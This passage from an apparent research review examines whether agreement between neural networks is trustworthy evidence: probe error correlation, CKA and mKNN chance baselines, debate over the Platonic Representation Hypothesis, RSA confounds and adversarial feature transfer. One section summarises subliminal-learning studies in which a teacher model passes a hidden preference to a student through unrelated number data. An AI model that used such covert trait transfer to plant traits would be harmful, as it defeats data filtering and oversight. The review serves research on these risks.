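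p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two probes on different models each accept all true statements and 20% of false ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept a false statement 4% of the time, so acceptance by both would have a likelihood ratio of 25. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between probes on models from the same family, which would raise the 4% to 9.8% and reduce the ratio to about 10. Across families the correlation was 0.26, which would give 8.2% and a ratio of about 12. Using a model from another family would therefore reverse only a small part of the reduction caused by correlation.

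The measured benefit of comparing models from different families was even smaller. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them for one type of probe, and 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them for another. The researchers had trained both probes in each pair on the same statements, which could have made their errors similar. When they used separate statements instead, the correlation fell by about 0.04 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other, so most of the dependence did not come from sharing statements.

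### Agreement that comes from the test items

Models can make the same mistakes because some test items are hard for any model. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained image classifiers that differed in one respect at a time, including architecture, starting weights and data order. Error consistency was about 0.7 whichever they changed. Changing the architecture made little more difference than allowing tiny random variations in the hardware's calculations.

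They then compared 11 very different image models. For 46.0% of the ImageNet test images, at least ten models were right, and for 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. When they removed these "trivial" and "impossible" images, error consistency fell to around zero for many pairs. Part of this fall was inevitable, because they had used the same models' answers to choose which images to remove. They argue, though, that pairs could still have agreed on the remaining images.

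A separate experiment supports their explanation. People shown one trivial and one impossible image correctly picked the one easier for a network 81% of the time. The impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed one in an unusual way. So the difficulty comes at least partly from the images, and two networks can agree on most of a test set while differing on the images that could distinguish them.

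### What makes networks converge

Released models usually differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which shared factor makes them alike. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues addressed this by training eight versions of DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels. They varied its size, the amount of training and the type of image. They measured how well each version's activations predicted recordings of human brains viewing photographs.

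All three factors mattered. Training roughly tripled the score of the largest model, and bigger models generally scored slightly higher. The researchers also trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, but the one trained on photographs ended up the most similar. Familiar images therefore increase convergence, but some convergence occurs without them. Because all eight models had the same objective, the experiment cannot show how much the objective contributes. It also compares models with brains, so the results may not apply to agreement between models.

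In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 existing image models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, they scored how similar every pair of models' representations was, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.76. This correlation depended more on the models' training objectives than on their architecture or size, and was highest for models that learn without labels. Models trained to match images with text had the most similar representations overall.

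But the models' training objectives and data partly varied together. For example, only the models trained on both images and text had used the largest datasets, so some of the apparent effect of the objective may come from the data. The study also mainly measured whether similarities between models carry over from one dataset to another, not how similar the models are.

Architecture may matter more than these results suggest. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights scored higher on a common similarity measure than trained ones, and that similarity cannot come from learning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three language models of one general design were more like each other than like a model of another design, regardless of which organisation trained them. However,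 a second similarity measure did not separate the two designs, and the comparison included very few models.

Networks that perform equally well can still have different representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks that recognised handwritten digits reached similar accuracy after different training histories, but their representations still differed after 50,000 updates of common training. Agreement between models is therefore more informative than it would be if every accurate network had to arrive at the same representation, although this result comes from one small experimental design and one main similarity measure.

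### Traits that pass through unrelated data

One model can pass a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with a bias towards a particular animal generated sequences of numbers, and they trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often, even though the data never mentioned it.

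Cloud and colleagues found this between models that started from the same weights, but not between those with different starting weights. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same point, training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves its weights in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the models must share the internal structures that link a bias to small changes in their outputs.

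Tang and colleagues found that a common starting point helps but is not necessary. They trained many pairs of small Pythia models and counted how often a student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. For these successful runs, they also measured how much higher the probability was than in a matching control.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in probability |
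|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from number sequences, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Developers commonly train small models on such probabilities from larger ones.

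*Beyond Owls* (2026) found no transfer between different models in a letter-counting test. A student built on the same model as the teacher gained 16.8 percentage points in accuracy, while a student built on a different model reached 9.5% accuracy, about the same as its control's 9.3%. The two studies used different models and traits, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

For interpretability, these experiments are mainly a reason to check where models come from. A model that learned from another's outputs may still acquire a trait even if every explicit mention of it was removed. However, the traits that the teacher passed on in these experiments were simple preferences and a counting skill, which researchers had deliberately given it. The experiments did not test whether features or circuits pass between models in the same way.

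## Similarity scores and what they show by chance

Researchers can compare the insides of two networks without matching up their parts. They give both networks the same inputs, record the activations, and calculate a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how similarly the networks arrange those inputs. The networks can also take different kinds of input, such as a photograph for an image model and its caption for a language model. Some of the broadest claims about convergence rest on these similarity scores, but two unrelated networks can also score well above 0.

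### Two common scores

For linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), the researcher writes the first network's activations as a matrix X, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of d units. The second network's activations form a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. CKA is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other, and every pair counts. If each network has only one unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units.

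Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) considers only the inputs closest to each other. If A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and B(i) is the same for the second network, then

mKNN = the average over all inputs i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

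The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose that two networks each represent six words by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. But the vehicles and the fruit have changed places, and CKA is only 0.25.

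CKA can also be high when mKNN is 0. Suppose network A places cat, dog, horse and cow at 0, 1, 3 and 4, while network B places them at 0, 3, 1 and 4. Each network also places four vehicles in the same pattern as its animals, 100 units further along. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN is 0, but CKA is above 0.99 because it mostly reflects the large gap between animals and vehicles.

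CKA stays the same when a representation is shifted, rotated, reflected or scaled equally in all directions, but changes when one direction is stretched more than another. With ordinary distances, mKNN is unaffected by any change that leaves CKA the same, and by any other distortion that leaves each input with the same k neighbours. It therefore doesn't measure how far away those neighbours are or which is closest. Being unaffected by rotation is useful for comparing models trained from different seeds, because they can encode the same information along different axes.

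### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here, images and text are the shadows, and networks supposedly recover more and more of the reality that casts them. This claim of convergence is the most ambitious of the three conclusions people draw from agreement.

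Huh and colleagues tested how many of 19 varied image tasks each of 78 image models could handle, and measured mKNN between the models on 1,000 photographs. Models that handled more tasks were more similar to one another. In a second experiment, they compared language models with image models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They calculated mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image models' arrangement of the pictures.

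The scores rose only to about 0.16, though, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They preferred mKNN because CKA also counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. That reason is sensible, and they were open about the change, but they chose mKNN after seeing CKA give a weak result.

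Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from random pairs. An ideal network of this kind gives observations a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to

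log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur near each other. If images and text each record every event in a one-to-one way, these probabilities are the same in both, so an image network and a text network must learn the same similarities. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues showed that colours have roughly the same layout whether one derives it from neighbouring pixels in photographs or from language models.

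Real images and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that a sentence may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they made captions more detailed, the models' similarity increased, which fits their view that missing information limits convergence.

### Why wider networks score higher

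In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that a network's size can raise its similarity score with another network even if the two have nothing in common. The first cause is width, the number of units in a layer.

Suppose all activations in both networks are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is the sum of n products of unrelated numbers. These products average 0, but their sum is rarely exactly 0, and its square averages about n. The matrix has d² entries, so the numerator of CKA is about d²n.

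In XᵀX, each of the d diagonal entries is a sum of n squares. Each such entry is therefore about n, and its square about n². The remaining entries, roughly d² of them, again have squares of about n. Together they add up to dn² + d²n, or dn(n + d). The denominator is the square root of this total for X times the square root of the same total for Y, which gives dn(n + d) again. Therefore

CKA ≈ d²n / [dn(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

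For mKNN the calculation is shorter. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). These are the null baselines, the scores that the measures give when there is no relation to find. With the 1,024 inputs that Huh and colleagues used, they are:

| Width d | CKA baseline | mKNN baseline (k = 10) |
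|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

More capable language models are usually wider, so their CKA with any image model could rise even without convergence. Using more inputs lowers the chance baseline. At a width of 4,096, it falls from 0.80 to 0.09 with 40,960 inputs.

Activations in trained networks are not independent random numbers, and their baseline is often lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

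√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. Each is the square of the sum of the variances along the representation's main axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances. The CKA score expected by chance therefore depends on more than width. If both networks have 4,096 units but an effective dimension of only 50, their baseline is about 0.05 instead of 0.80.

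Width also inflates the scores of related networks. Gröger and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which two representations share a signal and each adds its own noise. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width increases, however weak the shared signal is.

### Why deeper networks score higher

The second cause is depth. Researchers often do not know which layers of two models should correspond, so they compare all of them and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and another with 32 give 768 pairs of layers. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 768 would be about three standard deviations above the average. The effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but more layers still mean more chances of a high score.

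Gröger and colleagues tested this with artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. The highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. It also rose when they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score. A correction therefore has to account for the selection of the best pair.

### Correcting the scores by shuffling

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is a permutation test, which repeats the whole analysis after destroying any relation between the two models. For images and captions, it works like this:

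1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers of the language model.
3. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed.
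6. If the real score s is no higher than τ, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (s − τ) / (1 − τ).

For example, a score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.12 becomes 0.20. After rescaling, the two pairs of models exceed chance by similar amounts, even though their raw scores are very different.

If the models are unrelated, the real pairing is one more random pairing, so its score exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This reasoning requires interchangeable inputs. If a test set contains many frames from each of several videos, for instance, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that accounts for these groups.

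Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that calculations with random numbers explain why wider networks have higher CKA, because real representations are highly structured. They suggest that wider networks have room to keep the directions for different attributes closer to right angles, which reduces interference between attributes and makes the networks' representations more alike. If so, part of the increase in CKA with width reflects real similarity. But the permutation test shuffles the networks' actual activations, so it does not depend on the random-number model.

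### Local agreement without global agreement

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to the original comparison of images and captions, using 12 language models and 17 image models (204 pairs). For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
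| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA already subtracts the average effect of chance. The high correlation for raw linear CKA does not necessarily conflict with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, since a small rise can still be steady.

Calibration mainly removed the trend in CKA. The models remained related, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. Even for linear CKA, a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. mKNN still supported the claim that image and language models become more alike as language models improve, but the global measures gave it little support.

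Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement, like the two networks that had swapped vehicles and fruit. They also do not seem to agree on how close the neighbours are. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close inputs, most pairs of models did not score above chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly found that, across 204 pairs of models, the calibrated scores fell and their trend with capability weakened as the test required closer agreement on how similar neighbours are.

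This limits which interpretability findings the scores can support. Suppose one network arranges the twelve months in a circle and another in a lopsided loop. Each month could have the same two nearest neighbours in both, giving an mKNN of 1 with k = 2. That would be evidence that both networks had learned the order of the months, but not that both had learned a circle.

Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refutes it. Two networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one if agreement is perfect. When agreement is only approximate, neighbours can differ even if CKA is nearly 1, as the example with four animals and four vehicles shows.

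### Has calibration ruled out global convergence?

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself can remove or reverse a trend. The test subtracts roughly the highest chance score from the highest real score, even though the two may come from different layers.

For example, if a small language model's best real score is 0.30 and its highest chance score is 0.05, its calibrated score is 0.26. Suppose a larger model's best real score is 0.40, in a layer with a chance score of 0.05, but another layer with a high effective dimension has a chance score of 0.30, the model's highest. The larger model's calibrated score is then only 0.14, lower than the smaller model's. Comparing its best layer with that layer's own chance score would have given 0.37.

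Something similar happened with the LLaMA-1 language models, where calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the effective dimensions of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

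That explanation seems right for linear CKA, but it does not obviously explain the result for unbiased CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that unbiased CKA has an average chance score of 0 in every layer, so no layer should raise the threshold much. Yet the correlation between unbiased CKA and capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

They also point out that two networks can have low CKA and still agree about which inputs are more alike. If one network compresses all large distances, its CKA with the other can fall even though both put every pair of inputs in the same order from closest to farthest. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that two networks with different training objectives can differ in this way however much data the networks learn from. "Global agreement" can therefore mean agreement on the order of all distances or, more strictly, on their relative sizes, and CKA tests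 the stricter kind.

### How the test data affect the scores

With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, an input's neighbours are the closest 1% of a small, varied collection, and may not be very similar to the input. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one image model and one language model, mKNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be any other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the image model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

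A fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region as the collection grows, so the score should fall somewhat. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to this change of scale. But pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the score for images and captions remained stable. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently, and that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is coarse agreement.

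Whether language models become more similar to image models as they become more capable also depends on the test. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that similarity had levelled off among recent ones when they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to predicting text. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

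Poor captions could hide convergence, just as noisy measurements weaken a correlation. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this noise, and the correction changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of model size. However, Koepke and colleagues found that longer descriptions increased the similarity between image and text models only up to about 100 to 250 words, and that it stayed below the similarity between two image models. Herbst and colleagues also found much less agreement across modalities than within one.

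### What the networks might share

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks can have similar neighbourhoods but different overall arrangements. They assume that each object has a few attributes and that a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. Networks share the list of attributes but differ in the directions they use and in how much weight they give each attribute. Two objects with many attributes in common, such as a cat and a dog, are then close together in any good network. The distances between less similar objects depend more on the individual network.

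To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Image and language models were often more similar when compared by these items than by their original activations, as one would expect if their similarity comes from the attributes. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement varies roughly inversely with the square root of a word's frequency, much as the error of an average does with the number of samples. Some differences between networks may therefore come from having too few examples.

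This account helps explain convergence, but it does not establish where the shared attributes come from. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models of text, images, sound and brain activity share a geometry, but reject the Platonic conclusion. The geometry could come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. Additional models trained on human data would share these causes.

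Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic objection, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but sometimes also when a horse appears in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Correlation alone is not enough to tell which, because the state correlates with both. Finding the same pattern in a second network would not help, since its state would be just as ambiguous. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state, which is the kind of thing circuit analysis tries to do.

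A researcher who claims only that two networks group the same inputs together can test that with a calibrated score, without solving Fodor's problem. But the score does not identify the property behind the grouping. Shuffling the captions or photographs breaks every relation between the two networks, so a score above the shuffled ones shows only that some relation exists. Two networks could respond to different properties that occur together in the test photographs, like the detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies that Olah and colleagues described, and still have a high calibrated score.

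## Experiments in which the data produce the agreement

To find out how easily different networks can appear similar, researchers have built networks known to respond to different properties and compared them on inputs where those properties are correlated. Most of these experiments use a method related to CKA that neuroscientists developed to compare brains with each other and with computer models.

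### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has four steps:

1. Give the same n inputs to both systems and record each system's activity for each input.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs. A common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns.
3. Arrange each system's distances in an n × n table.
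4. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair of inputs once. This correlation is the RSA score.

With 50 inputs, each table holds 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 distances. Because the last step compares only distances, a researcher can even compare a network with a monkey's brain.

The distance tables compared in Representational Similarity Analysis (RSA) do not record which properties of the inputs caused the distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that responds only to how shiny an object is and another that responds only to its shape. A balloon and a light bulb are both shiny and round, while a dog is neither. Both systems therefore place the balloon near the bulb and the dog far from both, so their RSA score is high even though they respond to different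 properties.

Dujmović and colleagues call shininess and shape "second-order confounds" in this set of objects. Like an ordinary confound, a second-order confound varies with the category, but it also reproduces the pattern of distances between categories.

### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

Their simplest demonstration uses two systems with known formulas. Each input is a point x with two coordinates. In one system, the similarity between inputs x and y is

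exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which depends only on how far apart the points are (σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance). In the other, it is

x · y / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The researchers compared the systems on two datasets, each with two clusters of 50 points.

| | Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
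|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Dataset B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

In dataset A, the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. The distance-based and angle-based systems both separate them, and the two systems' tables are highly correlated. In dataset B, the clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only the distance-based system separates them, and the correlation is low.

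The high score on dataset A is an example of the mimic effect, in which systems that process inputs differently end up with similar tables. The change in score between the datasets is the modulation effect. It came entirely from the inputs, because the systems stayed the same.

### One pixel in each photograph

Dujmović and colleagues then produced both effects in image classifiers. They trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the typical distance between each pair of categories in one of the network's late layers. A computer search found ten pixel positions, one for each category, whose distances from one another correlated with these category distances at above 0.9. If the network placed cats near dogs and far from ships, for example, the cat position would tend to be near the dog position and far from the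 ship position. The researchers changed one pixel in every photograph, at the position for its category, and trained new VGG-16 networks on the altered photographs.

These pixel networks classified altered test photographs perfectly, but were near chance when the pixel was missing. The ordinary network did equally well with and without the pixel. Yet on the altered photographs, RSA scores between the ordinary network and the pixel networks were about as high as those between two ordinary networks. On the original photographs, scores between the ordinary network and the pixel networks were low.

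Ordinary features that the pixel networks might have kept but ignored when choosing an answer cannot explain their high scores on altered photographs. To check this, the researchers trained further networks with pixel positions that were unrelated to the category distances or followed them in reverse, and these networks scored much lower on the altered photographs.

The same control also limits what the experiment proves, because an arbitrary shortcut did not produce a high score. A high score required positions that the researchers had fitted to the other network. A high RSA score is therefore some evidence against two networks using unrelated features, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often natural confounds have similar patterns of distances. Correcting for chance, as in the previous section, would not help, because the match between the two tables is not due to chance.

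### From pixels to ordinary datasets

The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from the brains of two macaques in place of the ordinary network. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and captured responses to 3,200 images in eight categories. This time the shortcut was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, positioned to follow the distances between categories in the recordings. Networks trained from scratch on these images relied entirely on the patch. On images with the patch, their RSA score with the monkeys matched that of a network trained on natural images, although the monkeys had seen only the original images.

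Dujmović and colleagues argue that confounds that fit this well are plausible outside a laboratory because categories in ordinary datasets form a hierarchy. Cats and dogs are both animals, and they resemble each other more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. Distances based on any one of these properties would therefore form roughly the same pattern.

To test this, they used a well-known set of images of human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. They placed the pixels by hand, with those for living things close together and those for faces closer still, and did not fit the positions to any brain recordings. The resulting networks matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

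This makes it plausible that second-order confounds raise scores in real studies. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that the datasets used in current and past research are likely to contain them. But the evidence comes from simulations, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a confound explains any published result.

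Some philosophers would object that a pattern of distances simply is a representation, so two systems with the same pattern represent the inputs alike by definition. On that view, the ordinary network and the pixel networks have similar representations of the altered photographs but dissimilar representations of the originals, so any claim of similarity would have to specify the test images. Such a claim would also not show which properties the networks respond to, which is usually what interpretability researchers want to know.

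### Easy features dominate the score

Even without a confound, an agreement score can mostly reflect one feature that explains much of the variance in both representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the answers, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5%.

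Comparing distances magnifies this difference. Suppose the two features lie along perpendicular directions and each is present in half the inputs. With ten times the variance, the easy feature adds ten times as much as the hard one to the squared distance between two inputs that differ in both. The variance of the squared distances depends on the square of these contributions, so the easy feature accounts for about 100 times as much of it as the hard one.

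The effect on RSA was large. A network that answered both questions appeared very similar to one trained only on the easy question. Two networks that both computed hard features could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Hard features can also be computed in more than one way. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on but not both, or check separately for each input being on without the other. The intermediate results differ, so two networks that give the same answers can have different activations. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less of the representation than common ones.

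The bias can also favour the harder feature. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster. A feature can also be important even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. When the researchers shifted activations along the hard feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answers to the hard question without affecting its answers to the easy one.

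A high score may therefore mean only that two networks share their easiest or most common features. A low score is also ambiguous. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that information irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA and make networks with the same function appear arbitrarily different, and derives similar results for linear CKA.

### Different organisation behind the same score

Networks can also arrange the same information differently among their neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 40 small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. In 20 of them, an extra training objective pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. They compared both kinds with ordinary networks.

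| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The last measure of similarity treats each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses to the inputs, and compares the overall shapes of the two clouds of points. It detected the difference that RSA and CKA missed. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate on normal digits, but the specialised ones were somewhat worse on blurred digits and had more separate pathways for different digits.

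Bertram and colleagues conclude that the networks have fundamentally different internal architectures. That seems too strong, since the differences in behaviour and pathways were mostly modest and the large drop was in a measure of the property that the extra objective changed. The result is also partly mathematical, because CKA ignores rotations of the activation space, and a rotation can turn specialised neurons into mixed ones without changing any distance. Still, RSA and CKA cannot show that two networks contain the same specialised neurons. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their own measure identifies circuits either.

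### When the models agree but the label is wrong

In the pixel experiments, the networks relied on different features. Confounds in the training data can instead lead many networks to learn the same feature and people to misidentify it.

The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. A change designed to fool one network often fools others with different architectures and training images.

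*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that independently trained networks share features that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the paper calls a feature f useful if y × f(x) is positive on average over the images x. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. Training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust or visible to people.

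To test the idea, they made tiny changes to each training image until a trained network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. They chose the new class at random in one version and gave every class a fixed replacement in the other, so that all dog pictures might be labelled "cat".

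| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible features point to the wrong class, so a network that had learned from them would label real dogs as cats. The new networks must instead have learned from the tiny changes, which means these changes contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

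The researchers then trained five network designs on images altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. This supports the view that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn similar brittle features.

There are exceptions. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. They also cite Goh, who found that visible features leak slightly into the randomly relabelled images, though this explains only a little of the accuracy. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that brittle and robust features are related, and that the brittle ones may be more interpretable than they look.

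In interpretability research, a researcher may confidently give the wrong name to a feature that several models share. Suppose ten classifiers each have a unit that responds to photographs of dogs, and a researcher calls these units ear detectors. If the units actually respond to a faint texture that usually accompanies ears, the agreement shows that the networks share a feature, but not that the name is right.

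### How correlations in the data fix the geometry

More recent work explains transfer by how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature partly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

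aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second part is the interference. An adversary can exploit it by slightly changing many features whose directions overlap with the target's.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data and varied only which features tended to occur together. For each type of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks with different seeds and measured how often an attack on one network also worked on the other.

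| Correlations in the training data | Arrangement of features across seeds | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highly variable | 5% |
| Features linked in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| All features linked in a cycle | Nearly identical | 98% |

Here the researchers produced agreement between seeds by changing the data. When no features occurred together, each network could arrange them in its own way. When all the features were linked in a cycle, only one arrangement worked well, apart from rotations. So if networks with different seeds share a geometry, the cause may be which features occur together in their training data, as with the circle of months described earlier.

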